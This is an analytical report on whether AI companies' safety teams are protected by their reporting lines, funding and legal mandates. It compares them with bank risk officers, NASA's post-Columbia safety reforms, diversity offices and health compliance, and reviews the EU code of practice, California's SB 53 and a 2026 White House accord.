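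The charge that a team is cover for its company is easier to make when the team's results shape public opinion. Tom Cunningham made a version of it when he complained that OpenAI's economists had become an advocacy arm. Another version is the fear that Google's lobbyists will influence the responsibility team that joined their department in September 2026. For both groups, the most useful evidence would be a finding they published even though their employer's policy staff had wanted to keep it quiet.

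*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks (2025)* notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework, and recommends that an outside reviewer check. In the invented example, this would let legislators tell a strong team from a weak one. But a company whose framework promised "appropriate" safeguards at a "suitable" time could pass every year without doing much, so the reviewers would need thresholds and deadlines to check against.

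## Evidence from banks, spaceflight and equal-opportunity offices

Nobody can yet measure how reporting lines affect AI safety teams, because there are too few teams and most closed or moved too soon. Banks, space agencies and large employers have employed people to restrain their colleagues for much longer. Researchers and accident investigators in those fields have had more organisations to compare and outcomes they could count.

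### Whom a bank's risk officer answers to

A chief risk officer is the executive who watches for anything that could cost a bank a lot of money, such as too many loans to people who may not repay them. Like people who work on AI safety, good risk officers ask colleagues to give up some profit while business is good. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether a bank's performance depended on whom its risk officer reported to. They used company filings to identify the reporting lines at 85 of the larger listed American banks in 2006, the last full year before the crisis. They then calculated shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shareholders lost 26%.

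Share returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board, and 28 points lower at banks whose officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. These estimates adjust for size, capital, earlier returns and several other features. They imply that $100 of shares in an otherwise average bank would have ended up worth about $98 if the officer reported to the board and $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, which is profit as a share of the shareholders' money, averaged about 11% over 2007 and 2008 combined. It was nearly 10 points higher when the officer reported to the board and nearly 17 points lower when the officer reported to the chief executive.

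Titles and committees mattered much less. Shareholders did no better at banks that had a risk officer among the top executives. Banks with a risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. By the main estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year before its bank did better than one with no committee, and the average committee met four times.

These results rest on very few banks. Only seven of the risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. If one of those six banks had kept another 60 percentage points of its value, the average for all six would have risen by ten points. The other 72 banks are also a mixed comparison group, since many had no chief risk officer.

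The cause is uncertain too. A cautious board may both ask its risk officer to report to it directly and refuse dangerous loans, so an apparent effect of the reporting line may come from the board's caution. To rule this out, Aebi and colleagues would have needed something that pushed some banks towards one reporting line for reasons unrelated to the quality of their management, and they acknowledged that they didn't have it. When they added each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis to their analysis, as a rough measure of long-standing caution, the estimates for the two reporting lines changed little. One of the three researchers worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he had some professional interest in the finding that risk managers should be more powerful.

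### Strong risk offices and compulsory ones

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the risk offices of the largest American bank groups, 74 of them in an early version of the study. The score was based on features such as the risk officer's rank, the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and how often the board committee responsible for risk met. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which is the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score tended to come before lower tail risk.

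This timing makes it less likely that low risk produced the strong risk office. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in management quality. But a new chief executive may promote the risk officer and drop the riskiest business in the same year. The score also combines rank, pay and committee work, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of a reporting line.

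The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later made something closer to an experiment possible. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with similar banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the risk officer reduced risk, and one of the two comparisons gave weak evidence that the officer increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, possibly because of the law's other rules or the extra attention to risk.

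This finding doesn't refute the earlier ones. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could tell whether a bank had a risk officer, but not whom the officer reported to. The compliance deadlines also fell in 2015, the last year of their data, so the slowest banks had barely started. Their study is still the best evidence that creating a post achieves little by itself. They criticised Ellul and Yerramilli for defining the post so loosely that every bank in that study had a risk officer by 2008. That definition included chief credit officers, for example.

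They also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk, judging by their use of derivatives, after they hired a chief risk officer. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and they can multiply a bank's losses. The suggested explanation is moral licensing, people's tendency to allow themselves more latitude after doing something responsible. Product managers at an AI company could similarly check their own work less because they know a safety team will test it, although nobody seems to have measured this.

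*Risk governance*, a later study of American banks, links better performance and changes in tail risk to boards that adopt "risk appetite" practices, deciding in advance how much risk the bank may take. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is a written threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level. As with the other findings, the practices may not explain the results, because well-run boards may be more likely to adopt them.

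### The Shuttle programme paid its own safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

NASA's safety staff depended for most of their money on the Shuttle programme, which they oversaw. The programme "bought" their work from NASA's space centres, so its managers largely decided how much to buy. The Board concluded that this weakened the staff as independent advisers. The staff also had little ability to run detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information. At the Johnson Space Center, one official advised the Shuttle's manager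 on safety and also ran a supposedly independent review of that work for headquarters.

Engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area during Columbia's last flight, but Shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The safety staff in the main meetings said very little.

After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes and centres for funding. Government auditors objected in 1990 that these staff got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA didn't change the arrangement.

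The Board proposed a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for costs or schedules. It would set the engineering standards, and only it could grant waivers, which let the shuttle fly with parts that didn't meet those standards. The programme had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted in Warwick's FlightGlobal article.

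An accident inquiry can show how a failure happened better than it can show what would have prevented it. Many shuttles had flown safely under the same funding arrangement. To support its proposal, the Board compared NASA with two US Navy safety programmes and with the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. It reported a failure rate of 2.9% for Air Force launches that the corporation had checked, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the two groups may have had different rockets and budgets. The Board also chose organisations with good safety records, so its comparison leaves out any independent safety offices that failed.

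The Board also complained that the engineers who studied the safety of whole systems were too separate from NASA's other engineers to influence a design. The Aerospace Corporation avoided this problem because its staff had their own laboratory and followed each rocket from the first design requirements until after the flight. The Board was therefore recommending both separate funding and close technical involvement, which is more than a transfer to another department usually provides.

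### NASA's separate authority and its budget

The Board wanted NASA to have a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again. By 2005 NASA had given selected experts personal "warrants" to set technical requirements and approve exceptions, and was paying for their work from a central pool. The next year Michael Griffin, the agency's new head, began replacing the warrants. He gave the authority to the engineering organisations at NASA's centres, which were outside the programme managers' chain of command. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three such authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters.

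Before the shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against flying because more foam might come off the fuel tank. Griffin, the head of the agency, heard their case and launched anyway. The two officials didn't press the objection further, partly because the crew could have taken shelter on the International Space Station, and the shuttle returned safely. In 2003 the engineers' worries had not reached the senior managers running the mission, whereas this time Griffin had to take responsibility for overruling the objections. The separate authorities could make sure that he heard the objections, but they couldn't make him act on them.

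NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%. The later flights also benefited from changes to the fuel tank and from inspections in orbit.

A NASA decision memo (2018) records that senior managers reviewed the separate funding of the technical authorities and decided to keep it. Seven years later, the White House proposed to cut it. Under NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), the agency's total budget would fall 24% from its 2024 level. According to figures that a reader copied from the *Technical Supplement*, the budget for technical authority would fall 65%, from $196.1 million to $69.6 million. Beard reported in The Dominion Post, a West Virginia newspaper, that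 funding for the centre that independently checks NASA's software would fall from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. NASA described the changes as part of an effort to consolidate the programme.

Congress sets the budget, so these were only requests. But House Science Committee Democratic staff (2026) say that NASA began carrying out the request in 2025 without Congress's approval. It is unclear how much money the technical authorities lost.

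Separate funding stops a programme manager from punishing safety staff by buying less of their work, but it also gives the staff a budget line that someone more senior can find and cut. An AI company that moved its safety budget from research to head office would make the same trade-off.

### Who was responsible for diversity at 708 workplaces

The closest test of symbolic against accountable structures comes from equal-opportunity work. For *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly used federally required workforce reports from 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They also asked managers at each workplace which diversity practices it used and when it had adopted them. They could then see whether the share of managers who were white women, Black women or Black men rose after a workplace adopted a practice, allowing for trends that affected all employers.

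Some workplaces had tried to change how managers thought, through diversity training or by including diversity in managers' performance ratings. Others had offered mentoring and networking to women and minority staff. A third approach was to make particular people responsible for results, by writing a plan with goals, appointing full-time diversity staff, or setting up a committee from several departments to look for remedies and monitor progress.

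Training and ratings did least to change who became a manager, and training was followed by a small decline for Black women. Mentoring helped Black women considerably, but mentoring and networking had modest effects overall. Assigning responsibility brought the broadest gains. After a workplace set up a committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%, compared with about 27% for Black women and 12% for Black men. Full-time diversity staff brought gains of 11% to 14% for all three groups.

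These percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. A 19% rise in the odds would take white women from 20% of managers to about 23%, and a 27% rise would take Black women from 1% to just under 1.3%. But training, mentoring and networking also worked better at workplaces where somebody was responsible for the results. This is probably the most useful finding for safety work, because it suggests that the same activity can achieve more when a named person is accountable for it.

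The practices weren't assigned to employers at random. A new chief executive who wanted more women in management might have set up a committee and also promoted more women directly. Comparing each workplace with its own past removes lasting differences between employers, but not the effect of a change in leaders' attitudes that came at the same time as a new practice. The managers also had to remember or look up when each practice began, sometimes decades earlier.

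Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev studied 816 workplaces in *Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015). Some popular personnel rules, such as job tests and formal grievance procedures, tended to backfire, perhaps because managers resented losing their discretion. Reforms worked better when diversity managers or federal regulators monitored them. This supports the earlier finding about responsibility, but two of the researchers worked on both studies and the data were similar, so it isn't an independent replication.

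A safety office that can only offer training and advice resembles the weakest approaches in the 2006 study. The committees were more like an algorithm review board with a target. However, anyone could count the women in management each year, and many of the employers had to answer to federal officials. Employers subject to federal affirmative-action rules got better results from some programmes, so part of the apparent effect of internal structures may depend on an outside regulator.

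### Keeping compliance away from the lawyers

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services investigates fraud against public programmes such as Medicare, which pays for the care of older people. The inspector general's voluntary *General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) recommends that a health company's compliance officer report either to the chief executive, with independent access to the board, or directly to the board. It advises against letting the officer lead or report to the legal or finance department.

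The inspector general had explained in earlier guidance for hospitals, published in 1998, that separating compliance from the top legal and financial posts creates checks and balances and makes legal reviews and financial analyses more likely to be objective. Suppose a compliance officer finds that a hospital has overcharged Medicare for three years. The officer's job is to find out how much the hospital owes and make sure it repays it. The hospital's chief lawyer has a duty to defend it, and may advise people to write down as little as possible until the legal risk is clear. The finance chief would have to find the money. Even if both are honest, neither is the best person to decide how thoroughly the officer should investigate.

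This reasoning applies quite well to a safety team in a policy department, where lobbyists have a similar duty to defend the company. However, the inspector general didn't publish a comparison of companies with different reporting lines, so the reasoning isn't backed by measurements. Separation also has drawbacks. Lawyers hear early about disputes and investigations, and the law protects many of their conversations with employees, so a compliance officer outside the legal department may learn some things later.

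The guidance also allows the officer to report to the chief executive, which was associated with the worst results in the study by Aebi and colleagues. The arrangement in the guidance may differ because the officer also has independent access to the board. The Dodd-Frank Act similarly requires a bank's chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Under both the guidance and the Act, a chief executive can ignore a warning but can't easily keep it from the directors.

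### Which findings an AI company could use

The bank studies apply least well to AI companies. A bank that makes bad loans loses its own money, often within a few years, so its directors have good reason to listen to someone who could prevent the loss. An AI company may bear only a small part of the harm its models cause, and a board that represents shareholders might care no more about the rest than the chief executive does.

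Boards aren't always cautious, even with their own company's money. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the financial crisis, and on some estimates did worse. They suggested that boards had pushed banks to take risks that looked profitable at the time. A direct reporting line to an AI company's board would probably help most if the directors had a duty to consider people outside the company, which OpenAI says members of its safety committee have.

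NASA's funding problem applies better to AI companies, because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring losses. Whoever pays for testing can decide how much of it happens. If head office pays a safety team's wages but the team has to ask the research lab for computing time, the team is still in much the same position as the Shuttle's safety staff.

Assigning someone responsibility could also help, but the company would need a measure to judge that person by. It could track the share of serious faults that developers fix before launch, or how many weeks testers have with each model. Both numbers are easy to manipulate. A manager can reclassify a serious fault as a minor one, just as a bank can appoint a risk officer without giving them any power. Someone outside the manager's department would have to check the figures, and that person is much harder to ignore if a regulator requires the check.

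The bank studies can't be repeated with frontier AI companies because there are too few of them, but a large company could run a better test internally. Microsoft, for example, already does enough pre-release reviews for a comparison. It could give reviewers sign-off authority in a random half of its product groups, and in the rest a year later. Outside testers would then have to look for faults in the released products of both halves without knowing which was which, because reviewers with more power might find more faults simply by looking harder.

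## When rules require a safety function

A safety team that exists because of a rule should be harder to close than one that depends on an executive's support. AI companies now face several such rules: the European Union's code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, California's SB 53 law, and an accord that six American companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Some of these are easier for companies to ignore than others, and only the EU code goes into much detail about whom safety staff should answer to or what resources they need.

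### Which duties are binding

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the serious harms those models could cause. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties, although ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default way to demonstrate compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may use other appropriate methods, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

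A company therefore has to manage the risks but does not have to set up the committees the code describes. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 and is still subject to the Act. The code could still influence companies that don't sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

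SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is also binding and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable in California once a company includes it in the framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

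The fines are also small. In the earlier example, where closing a safety team saved $8 million a year, the company would have to be fined for eight violations a year to lose that saving. The finance director might worry more about the publicity, or about a European fine.

The White House accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, President Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

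In December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

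Public dates put some pressure on the companies, because reporters can easily ask in January whether each one has hired an auditor. Reporters will find it much harder to learn whether the auditor saw the right models. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

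### Whom the safety staff answer to

The EU code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for systemic risk among four groups:

- The executives who run research and product development are responsible for managing the risks their work creates.
- Another executive supports and monitors this work, including by conducting risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
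- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the board assurance that the whole system is adequate.
- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees it.

A company that does all of this, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. It can also try to show that a different arrangement works. Smaller companies may use simpler versions.

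This is the closest any of the three texts comes to specifying a department. The code would put the biology test from the first section under an executive who doesn't run research or product development. Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, couldn't be the monitoring executive under the code's standard arrangement, though OpenAI may have given that role to someone else.

Google's transfer of its responsibility team to global affairs fits the code better, because that department doesn't build models. The code separates the people who assess risk from those who develop the technology, but not from the company's lobbyists. The American guidance for health companies, by contrast, would keep compliance officers apart from the lawyers. A company could follow the EU's approach closely and still have the people who test its models for weapons risks answer to the head of public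 policy.

The White House accord includes a different kind of reporting line, with four layers, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Companies must have controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing. An independent board committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both groups that check them.

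This lets bad news reach the directors, but it doesn't specify who hires, promotes or dismisses the internal team. The head of research could manage its members as long as their reports reached the committee. The accord's team also has a narrower job than most of the safety teams in the earlier cases. It checks other people's controls, which is closer to internal audit than to finding out what a new model can do.

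SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety processes, but doesn't require a particular executive, committee or department. The law does more to protect individual employees. Developers may not punish employees for reporting certain serious dangers if those employees assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors and officers at least once a quarter.

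This protection depends on what employees do, so a company can't remove it just by changing their titles or moving them to the policy department. But it would have been of limited use to Dave, the interviewee who left an ethics job because he had no such protection. SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a biased hiring tool would not qualify as one.

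### Who pays for the work

Of the three texts, only the EU code deals with a safety team's resources. It requires a company's management to monitor whether the people responsible for systemic risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Helen King's assurances to Google's transferred team covered much the same resources.

The code sets no minimum for any of these and doesn't require a separate budget. A research lab could pay its own testers and decide how many processors they get, much as the Shuttle programme paid its own safety staff. If the code had applied when OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, the team could have argued that its share was too small for the risks, but it could not have cited a minimum from the code.

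The code's rules on records may help more. Companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Their safety frameworks must describe who is responsible for what. When a company updates its framework, it must include a log of what changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

If a reorganisation changed the responsibilities described in the framework, the company would have to explain the change to a regulator. Google gave staff and the public conflicting reasons for moving its responsibility teams in 2024 and 2026. An official who had both explanations could ask which one was right. The public might learn less, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

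The AI Office also needs enough people to read these documents. When the Commission published the final code, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, or about 7 to 20 per company. They also complained that constant urgent deadlines left nobody at the AI Office responsible for following what the most advanced developers were doing.

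| Text | Legal force | Reporting lines | Safety team's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Board oversight, and a monitoring executive who doesn't run research or product | Staff, money, information and computing appropriate to the risks |
| SB 53 | Binding | Company describes its own governance | No requirement |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Board committee receives reports | No requirement |

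### What companies had written down

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 evaluation of safety frameworks gives a rough idea of how far companies were from arrangements like the EU's. The median score for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that matched the best framework on each governance criterion would have scored 75%.

That gap of 55 percentage points was the widest in the evaluation. For risk analysis, a combination of every company's best practices would have scored only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, but some methods for analysing the risks of AI don't exist yet. If so, most companies could have improved their governance quickly had they wanted to.

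Scores were especially low for having a dedicated executive risk officer, the kind of executive the EU code describes, with a median of 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

OpenAI's governance scores varied widely. The company scored 75% for its decision protocols, the rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but 0% for having a committee of managers jointly responsible for the risks. Its Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations.

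This weakness mattered more after OpenAI divided responsibility for different risks among separate researchers in July 2026, because a committee of managers might have considered all their results together. The safety cases and extra reviews that OpenAI had introduced by November mostly strengthened the part that had already scored well. They would raise the 0% score only if they also made a standing committee of managers responsible for the risks.

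The evaluation measured what companies wrote in their frameworks, which can differ from what they do. Microsoft scored 25% on having a risk officer, although the head of its Office of Responsible AI reported to the company's president. A company could also gain points by describing a committee that never meets. The scores are most useful for judging which commitments an outsider could hold a company to, which are roughly the ones California could enforce under SB 53.

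### Meta's risk reviewers

Meta has had a stricter mandate than any of these, and its reviewers still lost their jobs. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. The settlement came with a 20-year order that required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document its decisions. Facebook also had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of the board could remove, and let an outside assessor examine the programme every two years.

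In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments and was also considering automation for more sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complicated problems. That October it laid off staff in its risk review organisation.

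Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, explained the cuts in a memo to staff. He wrote that replacing individual manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so some areas needed fewer people. A spokesperson said the change was a sign that the programme had matured.

This explanation is plausible for routine work. A company the size of Meta makes thousands of small product changes, and a person who checks the same ten points for each one will eventually miss something. Software applies the same rules every time, but it can also repeat the same mistake, and someone has to decide first which changes are routine. A product manager who fills in the form has an incentive to describe a change as low-risk.

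To check Protti's claim, the outside assessor could have experienced reviewers assess the products in a random sample of automated decisions, then count the serious problems that each process missed. Without that comparison, the layoffs show only that reviewers were easier to remove than the review requirement, because the order protected the compliance officers' jobs and the duty to review products but didn't set a number of reviewers.

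The order may still have protected Meta's privacy reviews, which the company could not simply abandon because the order required them. No regulator required the reviews done by Meta's Responsible Innovation team, so when Meta disbanded that team in 2022, product groups could decide how much of its work to continue. The comparison is loose because the two teams had different jobs.

### What a mandate leaves out

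Rules also affect which problems a team works on. A regulator needs something it can check, such as a test result, a threshold or a signed decision. The biology test produces all three, but a reviewer who persuades designers not to build a manipulative product may leave no record.

Suppose a company has ten safety staff. Seven test for dangers named in the rules, and three look for problems that nobody has listed. Without a legal mandate, there is a 30% chance that the company will close the whole team in the next round of cuts. With a mandate, it will certainly keep the seven and cut the other three.

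On average, seven people keep their jobs with or without the mandate. With it, all seven work on the listed dangers, while without it an average of 4.9 do and 2.1 work on unlisted ones. The mandate is better than no mandate if the list contains nearly everything that could go seriously wrong, but worse if the next disaster is something that only the other three would have found.

The EU code seems designed with this problem in mind. Besides testing for specified dangers, such as help with weapons, companies must follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. If their model leads to serious harm to a person's mental health, they must report it, usually within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. That could give a company a reason to keep studying how chatbots affect their users, although a harm that builds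 up over years may never become a single reportable incident.

Companies had promised little of this voluntarily. Stelling and colleagues found that most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. SB 53 could discourage them from promising more, because a company that commits to searching for unknown risks may have to defend its search after missing one, whereas it can easily prove that it ran a fixed list of tests.

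The accord's auditors could have a similar blind spot. Their task is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a monitor for biology questions works without asking whether the company should also monitor for anything else.
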